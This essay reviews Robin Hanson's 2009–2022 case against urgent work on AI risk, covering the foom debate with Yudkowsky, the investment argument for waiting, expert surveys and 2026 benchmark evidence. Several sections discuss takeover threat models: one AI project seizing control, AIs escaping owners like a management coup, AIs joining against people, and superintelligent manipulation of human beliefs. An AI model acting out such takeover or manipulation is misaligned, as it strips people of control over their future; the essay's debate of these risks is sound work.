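# Robin Hanson's arguments against urgent concern about AI risk, 2009–2022

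## What did Hanson claim, and why did he think work on AI risk could wait?

Robin Hanson is an American economist who argued, mostly on his blog Overcoming Bias, that society had little reason yet to make AI catastrophe a priority. He recalled in *AI Progress Estimate* (2012) that he was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames Research Center. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists work on machine learning at Lockheed and Bayesian statistics at NASA, then a doctorate from the California Institute of Technology and, since 1999, a post in economics at George Mason University.

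For some years Hanson shared the blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the few people then writing about the dangers of AI. From June to December 2008 the two argued there over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would take over the world. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They debated the question again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson reported in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He gave the shift little weight, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

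### Foom, ems and the outside view

"Foom" is a nickname for a local intelligence explosion, in which one initially small AI project improves so fast, within hours to months, that it becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. As Hanson described it in 2017, a small team finds a big improvement in the architecture of its AI. The better system helps the team find more improvements, which help it find still more, while every other team advances much less. Eventually the system outperforms the whole outside economy at some key task, perhaps theft or invention, and uses that advantage to gain control of everything else.

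In 2008 Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10 percent. This was their largest disagreement, and Hanson granted a good deal around it. In the opening statement that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. He even called the subject "well worth considering now". (By 2012 he thought the wait was probably at least a century.)

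Hanson forecast explosive economic growth from AI. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he treated history as a series of abrupt jumps in the rate of economic growth and argued that machines with human-level intelligence could set off another. He still held this view in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as writing that a transition of about a decade might leave the world economy doubling every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. But he denied that one project would pull far ahead of everyone else during such growth. Magnus Vinding is right, in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, to call this the main point of contention in 2008.

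Hanson guessed that the first machines to match people would be brain emulations, or "ems". An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. In 2008 he estimated from trends that ems were two to six decades away, sooner than most veteran AI researchers expected hand-written code to succeed. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, is about the society ems might form.

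All these forecasts rely on the outside view, which means forecasting a case from the record of similar past cases instead of from a theory of its inner workings (the inside view). The distinction comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Hanson (2005) shared it with a mailing list of futurists in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems with similar causes, where people planning from the inside tend to be too optimistic. He thought it failed for anything really new, where he said people end up disputing which past cases count as similar, a quarrel he named "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Hanson partly conceded this point. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth jumps did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

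### The case for waiting

Hanson's case for delay also takes an outside view. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 23, 2022), he starts by assuming that AI will develop like energy or transport, with many suppliers competing, abilities rising gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appear.

On that assumption, people who start early know too little about the systems they want to control. Hanson claimed that people have usually controlled a system by knowing in detail how it does the concrete tasks where losing control would matter. In 2022, he thought people had only vague ideas of what AIs that did a large part of the economy's work would look like. He had made a similar argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that researches the future of AI. People in the year 1000, he said, could have done nothing useful about nuclear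 war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He argued that it would have been silly for them to found an academic field to study these problems, because a field is worth building only shortly before somebody needs it.

Early work also uses money that donors could instead invest to fund more analysis later, when analysts will understand the problem better. At a real return of 5 percent a year (an illustrative rate, not Hanson's), one dollar grows to about $130 over a century but only to about $2.65 over twenty years. The argument is therefore strong for someone who shares Hanson's belief that human-level AI is a century or more away, but much weaker for someone who expects it in two decades. Human-level AI here means AI that can do nearly all the mental tasks people do, at least as well as people do them.

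Hanson also argued that an AI's owner takes most of the loss when it fails, and so has its own reasons to be careful. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to passengers, the firm will notice quickly and replace it, and its neighbors needn't worry much. Hanson compared an AI that escapes its owner's control to a management coup, in which the people running a firm or an army stop answering to those they work for. Owners already guard against coups, and he saw no reason for outsiders to worry more about an owner losing a firm to an AI than to a group of humans. Where bystanders could get hurt, as with cars and planes, he would rely on liability and insurance.

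It follows that outsiders need to act early only in unusual circumstances, and in 2017 Hanson found only two that would qualify, foom and a wish to bind all future generations to the values of the present one. Foom qualifies because a project that outgrows the world harms people who had no part in it, and no court or competitor can restrain it afterwards. It also comes without warning, which Hanson illustrated with numbers for AI Impacts. If AI arrives all at once and the average wait is two centuries, each year carries a 1-in-200 chance, and he considered half a percent for next year high enough that people had better do something now. If progress comes in many small advances instead, the arrival date might fall 10 percent earlier or later than the average, and people will see it coming.

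Binding the future would need early work for a different reason: every generation so far has lost control of the world to its successors. Hanson thought this problem was very hard and perhaps not worth solving. He saw value drift, meaning change over time in what powerful agents want, as a worry about change in general that had little to do with AI in particular.

Hanson still thought some people should work on AI risk, because somebody always has to be asking whether the time has come. He told AI Impacts that a dozen people could be enough, or perhaps 100 if their work also advanced something else, such as decision theory. He minded the researchers less than the much larger group of people who think about the long-term future and talk about little besides AI. He wanted scenarios to get attention roughly in proportion to their probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. He also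 worried that years of early alarm would teach the public to dismiss the subject as fearmongering before the problem became acute.

### The 2017 poll

In August 2017, Hanson asked his Twitter followers why AI risk would be a priority now. He named three motives: foom, value drift (a default future with bad values) and a collapse of property rights.

This poll is weak evidence, whatever the result. People who follow an economist on Twitter and choose to answer are not a sample of those who work on AI risk, and a label of a few words can't capture why someone finds a problem urgent. The question also left out many of his critics' view that AI may be fairly near and the research slow. Hanson later said that when he called foom the main reason for concern, he meant it was the best argument and wasn't trying to sort people by motive, and a poll about motives can't settle which argument is best.

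### Reasons for early work without foom

The most direct reply came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in August 2017 and posted in 2019, gives four reasons for urgency that hold even if progress spreads across the world. Property rights may fail once AIs are far more capable than people. Giving an AI human values and keeping them stable will probably cost a lot in design and operation, so if the first human-level AIs lack those values, aligned ones may never become competitive. AIs' share of the economy may grow very fast by human standards, even if the growth is slow by AI standards. And a superintelligent AI might manipulate people's beliefs and values even while their property stays legally secure.

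The point about competitiveness weakens the case for waiting the most. If unaligned systems are cheaper and get established first, a solution that arrives later may find no buyers, however much money people have saved for it. Dai asserted that aligned systems would cost more but did not estimate how much more. One commenter replied that developers will build in a fair amount of control anyway because nobody wants an uncontrollable AI, but conceded that full alignment of values is probably much harder.

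In the comments, Hanson argued that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted", so a large effort after the first clear signs of trouble would be enough. Another commenter offered general relativity as a counterexample, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. Dai added that keeping researchers out of alignment today would not produce more of them later, and that future donors might find talent just as hard to buy as present donors do. He thought the safest approaches depended on hard philosophical questions that might take a century to answer, in which case it would be hopeless to wait for a clear ten-year warning before starting. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and expected the useful work to begin once people could see what form the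 systems actually took.

Nobody in this exchange had data on how alignment research responds to money or time. *While I've written on this many times before, it seems time to restate my position* quotes a 2023 passage in which Hanson wrote that a transition of about a decade gives ordinary software testing plenty of time to notice alignment problems. Dai thought a ten-year warning was far too short. They differ partly because noticing a fault is usually much quicker than learning how to fix it.

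Commenters on Dai's post also debated when work on AI risk should start. One expected people in the industry to notice problems and begin work in time. Another asked how that differed from the current situation, since staff at DeepMind and OpenAI had already noticed a problem and started work. Hanson responded to the suggestion that the warning signs had already appeared by saying that AI of the relevant kind was not "remotely close", and that outsiders should discount calls for more funding from people who live on that funding. Dai replied that he took no salary for this work and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano was spending his own money on it.

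The case for waiting also depends on people being able to reverse the mistakes they notice. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell argued that the danger comes from deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, a step that may be irreversible. They added that one can hold this view without thinking superintelligence is imminent. If they are right, the loss from a first serious failure could be permanent, and savings would be no use afterwards.

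The 2022 post drew blunter criticism. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on a linkpost to it on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, complained that Hanson "isn't engaging with the arguments for risk" and was offering his own argument for safety instead. Kokotajlo wrote that plenty of people who expect gradual progress, including Christiano, still fear AI coups, and that Hanson should say which of their premises he rejects.

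The complaint is about half fair. Hanson admitted in the post that he had read only a small fraction of the recent literature, and said he was puzzled that experts who reject Yudkowsky's scenario still find the work urgent. But Dai had given him four reasons three years earlier, and the post doesn't discuss the cost of alignment or the danger of manipulation. Kokotajlo, however, wrote as if Hanson had never replied to Christiano, though Hanson had published a reply in 2019.

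Kokotajlo suggested that Hanson read his story *What 2026 Looks Like* and point to the part he found implausible. Hanson read it and saw nothing that called for advance preparation. Kokotajlo explained that the catastrophe would come in the part he had never written, probably in 2027 or 2028, when chatbots would have become planners with superhuman skill at persuasion and coding. Hanson could believe that AIs would become powerful, but he doubted that they would naturally join forces against people.

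In response, Kokotajlo imagined an island, Atlantis, with ancient Greek technology and cliffs that no invader can climb. Europeans arrive in 1500 and may land only with permission, as traders, craftsmen, servants and slaves. Local law forbids Atlanteans to understand European ideas, which represents people's inability to keep up with AI. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the natives a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans should have been frightened in 1500, even though the change was gradual and the newcomers began by serving them. He assumes that the Europeans will side with each other against their hosts, but Hanson questioned whether AIs would do the same. The story is more persuasive as an argument for acting early, because the islanders' easiest remedy was to refuse permission to land, and they could do that only at the start.

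Others in the thread argued about probabilities. One commenter said a large part of the reason to work on safety now was that superintelligent AI could arrive within the next few decades. Hanson replied that this possibility isn't enough, because there must also be something useful to do now that beats investing the money. Another commenter thought a two-thirds chance of developing, this century, a technology that might kill everyone was easily the most important thing going on. But no probability of arrival, however high, shows that useful work can be done now. To answer Hanson, someone would have to identify research that people could do on the systems of 2022 and that would still help with much stronger ones.

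## Why did he doubt that one AI project could overtake the world?

Hanson thought that an intelligent person, firm or machine has many useful mental abilities, and that there is usually no quick way to improve them all. He thought people who feared foom treated intelligence as a single thing that a clever team could learn to make more of. He made fun of this in *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), which imagines someone discovering a grand theory of "betterness" and using it to improve their health, their wealth and, above all, the theory itself. After a few rounds, this person might win every election or raise an unbeatable army. Nobody worries about this, because nobody expects such a theory to exist. Hanson thought "intelligence" was nearly as loose a word as "betterness".

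He allowed one exception, for cases where something holds back many abilities at once, as a drug can cloud a person's whole mind. Removing it improves them all. Otherwise, he thought theories that were both very general and very useful were rare, and he wanted some sign that one existed for intelligence before taking seriously the fear that one project could overtake the world.

### Outrunning everyone else

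In 2014 Hanson turned this into an argument about growth, in response to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought that AI would probably go from human level to far beyond it within years at most, and perhaps within minutes, and that the first project to get there would probably rule the world. Hanson asked how one small project could improve software so much faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else was also trying.

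A system that does well at a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, each specialized for part of the work. To become a much better innovator across that range, it would need much better versions of most of them. Hanson thought this was far more than a project the size of the first nuclear weapons programs could produce. He compared the idea that one project could do it to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry" in his shop, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

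To illustrate the growth foom requires, suppose a project starts with a millionth of everyone else's resources. Its resources would have to double about twenty times relative to everyone else's to catch up, because 2^20 is roughly a million. To do that in ten weeks, they would have to double every half week. At its present pace, the world economy would take 300 years to double twenty times.

The project gains on the world only if it grows faster than its rivals. If half of its progress leaks out, so that rivals double once for every two doublings inside the project, it needs forty doublings in those ten weeks. If its advances reach everyone equally and at once, its share stays at a millionth however fast the world grows. Hanson accepted that better software helps people write still better software, but if that feedback works nearly as well outside the project, it gives the project little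 advantage. The project could keep its advances secret, but then it couldn't make money by selling them.

The argument also depends on the project's starting size. A project with a thousandth of the world's resources needs only ten doublings to overtake the world, so the argument is weaker against a very large company than against the small team in the usual foom scenario.

Hanson also drew on his nine years in AI research, during which he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture, the overall design of a system, make a huge difference compared with another. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen compressed reasons from Hanson's book. They include the claims that progress in algorithms seems to follow progress in hardware, that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing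 culture, which may take only a small difference in brains. A commenter complained that the works Hanson cited made a much weaker case than his confident wording suggested, and Muehlhauser agreed, though he ranked Hanson among the best-informed critics of foom.

Large language models have since weakened the argument about modules. Hanson observed in 2022 that fairly simple architectures, trained on very large datasets, performed impressively on a wide range of tasks. So developers can improve translation, programming and essay writing together instead of one at a time, at least while more data and computing power keep improving results. But several companies learned to build such models, and Hanson's argument about outrunning rivals can hold without his argument about modules.

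### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

One project could still get far ahead if progress were lumpy enough, coming in a few large advances instead of many small ones. A team that made a large enough advance might be too far ahead to catch before anyone copied it. Hanson thought research on innovation clearly showed that most of the value usually comes from many small improvements, though he granted exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

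In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought it looked much more like his view of AI than Hanson's, because the program had discarded all human knowledge of Go and become stronger very quickly, without even redesigning itself. Hanson replied that one big advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how AI advances vary in size, just as one huge earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

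Hanson's reply about lumpiness is fair, provided his earlier estimate left room for advances this large. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's other point, that Hanson expected AI to progress slowly because it had to duplicate the work of human civilization, and this program had skipped that work. But the work is easier to skip in Go than in most jobs, because the rules are exact and the winner is clear, so a program can generate unlimited practice for itself.

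Yudkowsky also asked what would change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test based on citations. In most disciplines, citations are distributed among papers from the same year in nearly the same way, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. He expected to find no such concentration.

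Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2014), in *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals*, found a similar regularity when they compared institutions and journals instead of disciplines. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was about 0.66 for institutions and 0.58 for journals.

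In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. Citation inequality stayed at about 0.60 until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Inequality then rose to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. If citations followed a lognormal curve exactly (the shape Hanson's source fitted to them), that rise would increase the top 1 percent of papers' share of citations from about 13 percent to about 19 percent.

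This counts somewhat against Hanson's expectation, but it differs from his test in two ways. Lu and colleagues followed all of computer science over time, while he wanted to know whether machine learning differs from other fields. They also measured each year's flow of citations, while his curves compare papers published in the same year. His test would require the same coefficient for machine learning and many other disciplines, computed from papers of the same age.

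Even then, citations might not measure the size of an advance. Hanson acknowledged that if citations depend on a paper's rank within its field, every field will have the same curve however lumpy its progress. He thought that would be surprising and wanted evidence for it. Papers also attract citations because they already have many. Citation counts for individual improvements also wouldn't show a jump that came from combining them. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first atomic bomb added nothing to its yield on their own, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

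A bigger problem with using citations to judge foom is that rivals have read the heavily cited papers. The Transformer was a big step, but its inventors published it, so every other laboratory could build on it. Concentrated citations could be evidence that machine learning advances in big steps, but not that one project could keep a big step to itself.

### One system or many services

In 2019 Hanson found a partial ally in Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on nanotechnology. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a collection of narrow services, many of them from separate firms. Learning a task and doing it could even be separate services. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson noted that Drexler was writing about lumpy tasks, while his own argument concerned lumpy innovation, where progress comes in a few large advances. One system might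 do every job in the economy and still be the product of many small improvements.

The critics Hanson answered in that post expected unified systems to outperform divided ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought deep learning showed that a system trained from end to end beats one that people have divided into parts. He expected services to come first and a single general agent to then outperform them at most tasks. Peter McCluskey suggested that if people had to check every step of an AI's plan for curing cancer, the cure might come hours or months later than an undivided agent could deliver it. He had no realistic example in which the delay would give people a strong reason to use such an agent, but this one came close enough to worry him. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't split cleanly and that merging services that need similar abilities would be more efficient.

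Hanson replied with an argument from the economics of firms. Marx and Engels had expected a few giant companies to take over each industry, and most scholars now think they were wrong. Firms tend to make things themselves when the work needs close coordination or when contracts are hard to write. Without such reasons, smaller firms are usually more efficient. He thought the critics were repeating Marx and Engels's mistake about firms and also making a beginner's mistake about software, underestimating how much internal structure a large system needs.

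On tasks, the critics have done better so far. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, and companies usually adapt one of them to a new job instead of training a separate system from scratch. Training such a model costs so much that few firms can compete at the front, which makes the industry more concentrated than Drexler's picture suggests. Several firms do compete there, however, and that was Hanson's main concern in arguing against foom. (Whether people would be safe among many AIs is a separate question.)

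### Yudkowsky's reply and the choice of past cases

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as a question about the returns, in added intelligence, that an AI gets from using its intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is roughly the number of new fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below one, grows steadily if k is slightly above one, and explodes if k is far above one. Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view of AI as roughly the second case.

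The speed of reinvestment matters as much as the return. The first nuclear reactor, in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 but doubled its output only every two minutes, because its growth depended on neutrons released after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected an AI to avoid most of the delay in reinvesting its gains, since it could rewrite its own code or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory.

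Yudkowsky pointed to evolution as evidence for high returns, because it doesn't seem to have needed ever more time for each improvement in the brains of human ancestors. Evolution couldn't use those better brains to redesign the next generation, but an AI could use its gains at once. He admitted that this was hard to quantify, and human ancestry is a single case.

None of this yet gives one project a lead over the others, so Yudkowsky offered two comparisons. China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees received none of the genetic improvements of human ancestors and kept falling further behind. Yudkowsky thought AI projects might resemble the second case, because their designs would be incompatible and the leaders would keep secrets. But he conceded that sharing had sped up progress in chess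 programs, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, led him to call a takeoff spread over many AIs "not completely unthinkable".

His best point is that fast growth can turn a short lead into an enormous one. Imagine two projects on the same path, one of them seven days behind. If their abilities double every three months, the leader is about 5 percent ahead. If they double every half day, seven days contain fourteen doublings and the leader is about 16,000 times ahead. Hanson's claim that shared advances cancel out therefore needs the sharing to be quick compared with the growth. (Faster AI might also make copying faster, and then the seven days would shrink.)

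Yudkowsky also gave examples of the "reference class tennis" he had complained about. Hanson's reference class was earlier jumps in economic growth, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Someone else online used past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true.

Yudkowsky wanted to model the causes instead. He cited the economist Robert Lucas, who warned that a pattern in past data can break when the conditions behind it change. Chips improved at a steady rate while human engineers designed them. If AIs running on those chips take over the design work, there is little reason to expect the old rate to continue.

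This is a good argument that growth will speed up, but Hanson already expected AI to make the world economy double in months. It is a much weaker argument that one project will get far ahead of the others. Which past cases are relevant to that question depends on whether rival AI projects are more like trading countries or separate species, and that depends on how quickly one project can get what another has learned.

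### What had changed by 2026

Hanson wrote in *Foom Update* (May 2022) that the new language models gave him no reason to think foom more likely. The models had done "basically zero" self-reflection or self-improvement, and the best of them were not much better than the second and third best. He conceded that architecture seemed to have a substantial influence on performance, though perhaps no more than in most earlier AI. He called all this weak evidence, because he thought human-level AI was still a long way off.

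His first observation is out of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every attempt, so only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them could differ. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

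Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. If a model plans AI experiments better than experts do, it can help build its successor, although Opus 5.5 wasn't rewriting itself in these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports from the leading laboratories that AI already does a large amount of their research and development.

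The loop is still incomplete. The quality of the models' final results, as opposed to the speed of reaching a given score, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became about half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. An AI reviewer found no component new to the literature in the 540 model submissions it classified. The experts' submissions had none either, so this is a poor reason to rank the models below people. Most of the better entries combined or modified known methods, which is close to how Hanson thought innovation usually works.

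Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems and didn't test whether they could pick good ones. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *IdeaTaste*. They had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The comparison may undervalue good ideas that nobody happened to try, but the result suggests that people still contribute a good deal to choosing what to work on.

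Hanson's second observation has held up better. In October, models from four developers scored within five points of each other in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. The best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53, as did another Anthropic model.

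Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed models in time. On December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 had trailed by two to six months when they came out, so the faster progress of 2026 had not yet widened the gap in time. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of AI ability, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

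AI has begun to speed up AI research across the field, without one project getting far ahead. But a steady lag in months gives less protection against a dominant project as progress gets faster. If a follower is 93 days behind in the research skill that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, and efficiency doubles every three months, the leader is about twice as efficient. If the doubling time fell to a week and the lag stayed the same, the leader would be about 10,000 times as efficient. Public scores might not reveal such a lead, since Raschka warns that laboratories may reach a given score earlier with models they keep private.

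## How far away did he think human-level AI was, and what did researchers tell him?

Hanson's case for waiting relies on human-level AI being a long way off. In 2012 he estimated that it was "at least a century" away, based on what researchers told him about past progress rather than on their forecasts. He had just been to a conference on probability in AI, where he asked a few people with twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human abilities it had covered in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration.

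He kept asking until 2017, at workshops and private events and after his own talks, and added the answers to his post. He wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happen to have done well. The table gives nine of the answers, and its last column shows how long each field would still need at the same pace.

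| Year | Researcher | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Accelerating? | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | No | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | No | 180 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer recorded | 80 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer recorded | Over 1,980 |
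| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer recorded | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Yes | Over 1,980 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | No, slowing | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Yes, in the last five years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Yes, but only in the last five years | 380 |

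(Constraint satisfaction means finding an arrangement that obeys a set of rules, such as a school timetable.)

The early answers fit Hanson's picture of slow, steady progress better than the later ones. From 2014 on, four people reported acceleration: Dollar, Kautz, Legault and David Kelley, who worked on big data. The last three dated it to the previous few years, when deep learning was taking over much of the field. The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one of the four, though the table below it lists them all.

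### From percentages to years

A field that has covered a fraction f of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years needs another 20 × (1 − f)/f years at the same pace. That is 380 years for 5 percent, 180 for 10 percent and 80 for 20 percent. Human-level AI would presumably require most fields to reach that level, so Hanson concluded that it was at least a century away and maybe many centuries.

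The result depends heavily on the pace staying the same. A field that covered 5 percent of the distance in the last twenty years would need another 380 years at that pace. If its pace now starts to double every decade, it would need about 48 years, and if the pace doubles every five years, about 29. Changing the estimate of past progress matters much less. With a ten-year doubling, a field that had covered 10 percent instead of 5 would arrive only ten years sooner.

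People in the field also wouldn't notice much for a long time. Twenty years into those 48, they would have covered only about 16 percent of the distance, and if asked, they would say that human-level performance was still very far away. So a low percentage is weak evidence that human-level AI is far off unless there is also good evidence that progress isn't accelerating. Hanson had recorded an answer on acceleration from only about nine people.

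### Why he didn't just ask for a date

AI researchers who were asked directly how long human-level AI would take usually said 40 or 50 years. When AI Impacts raised this with Hanson in 2019, he agreed that researchers say so but doubted that anyone should believe them, because they give quite different answers when the question changes. In one survey, they expected computers to be able to do nearly everything long before most people lost their jobs, though Hanson thought computers would do everything once they could do it more cheaply.

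He explained the mismatch with construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think about near and distant things. When people are asked about something abstract and far off, they reason confidently from a simple theory and neglect the messy details, but they see the difficulties when asked about something close and specific. Someone may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day but much less sure about next week with their current partner. Hanson thought the question "when will we have AI?" invites the first kind of thinking. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years will remember the obstacles when asked how many of those problems are solved.

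He also distrusted the excitement that follows an impressive demonstration. In the 1960s, he said, people thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they didn't appreciate how many other kinds of task there were. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalled making the mistake himself. In 1983, as a 25-year-old graduate student in physics, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations and concluded that machines must be getting close to human thinking, so he quit and headed for Silicon Valley.

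Hanson was right that researchers' dates are inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

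Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This fits Hanson's idea that concrete details make people more cautious. But Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations, and the two questions differed in other ways. For instance, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

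Inconsistent answers show that some of them are wrong, but not that the later date is better. Hanson's explanation would gain support if researchers who were asked his question about past progress gave answers that implied much later dates than the ones they gave directly.

### The same question, asked of more people

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's poll of about fifteen people with a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The researchers in the 2016 survey estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they started working in it. Counting from 2020, Hanson's sample implies a median of 372 more years, compared with 36 for the 107 usable answers from the larger survey.

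Researchers in the same survey also gave dates directly, and the median was again 36 years from 2020. The two methods also gave similar results in 2023, when Grace and colleagues got 19 years by extrapolating from past progress and 24 by asking for a date. Thinking about the obstacles in their own area did not make these researchers noticeably more cautious, so most of the gap between Hanson's estimate of centuries and everyone else's estimates of decades must come from who he asked.

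Hanson had an answer to this. He had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field, and in February 2020 he suggested by email that AI Impacts look at the same group. It made a large difference:

| Time in the field | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

The sample is only eight people, and 142 years is still well under half of 372, but the pattern is the one Hanson expected. AI Impacts offers two explanations. Newer researchers may overrate the progress they have seen, as Hanson's argument requires. Or most of the progress may be recent, in which case the veterans are averaging a few fast years with many slow ones.

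The second explanation looks better. In 2016, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. In 2023, 60 percent said so, and only 17 percent said the first half had been faster. If progress has sped up, a twenty-year average is a worse guide to the next decade than a five-year one, so researchers who extrapolate from longer careers will be less accurate.

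Hanson's way of finding people may account for some of the remaining difference. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that his small sample might by chance have drawn on slow fields or people who were hard to impress. She also pointed out that he polled people in conversation and that their answers agreed with his own views. Even if he didn't steer the answers, people who have just heard a speaker explain that AI is centuries away may shade their answers toward his, or those who disagree may not come up to him afterwards.

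The bigger surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, so it left out areas such as knowledge representation and analogical reasoning. If human-level AI needs advances in those areas and progress there is slow, 36 years is too short an estimate.

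It is also unclear what "10 percent of the way" means. Distance to human-level language ability has no unit, so two people who agree about every fact could still give very different percentages. Grace wondered whether some respondents expect steady exponential growth but don't think of it as acceleration. In the 2016 survey, answers about machine learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years, while answers about a narrow subfield implied 44. If the whole field can't reach human level until its parts do, the estimate for the whole field should be at least as long.

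### Computing power

Researchers made their twenty years of progress while the computing power available to them was growing, roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before the poll. If "the same pace" includes the same growth in computing, then over 372 more years, or 18.6 periods of twenty years, computing power would grow by a factor of 1000^18.6, or about 10^56.

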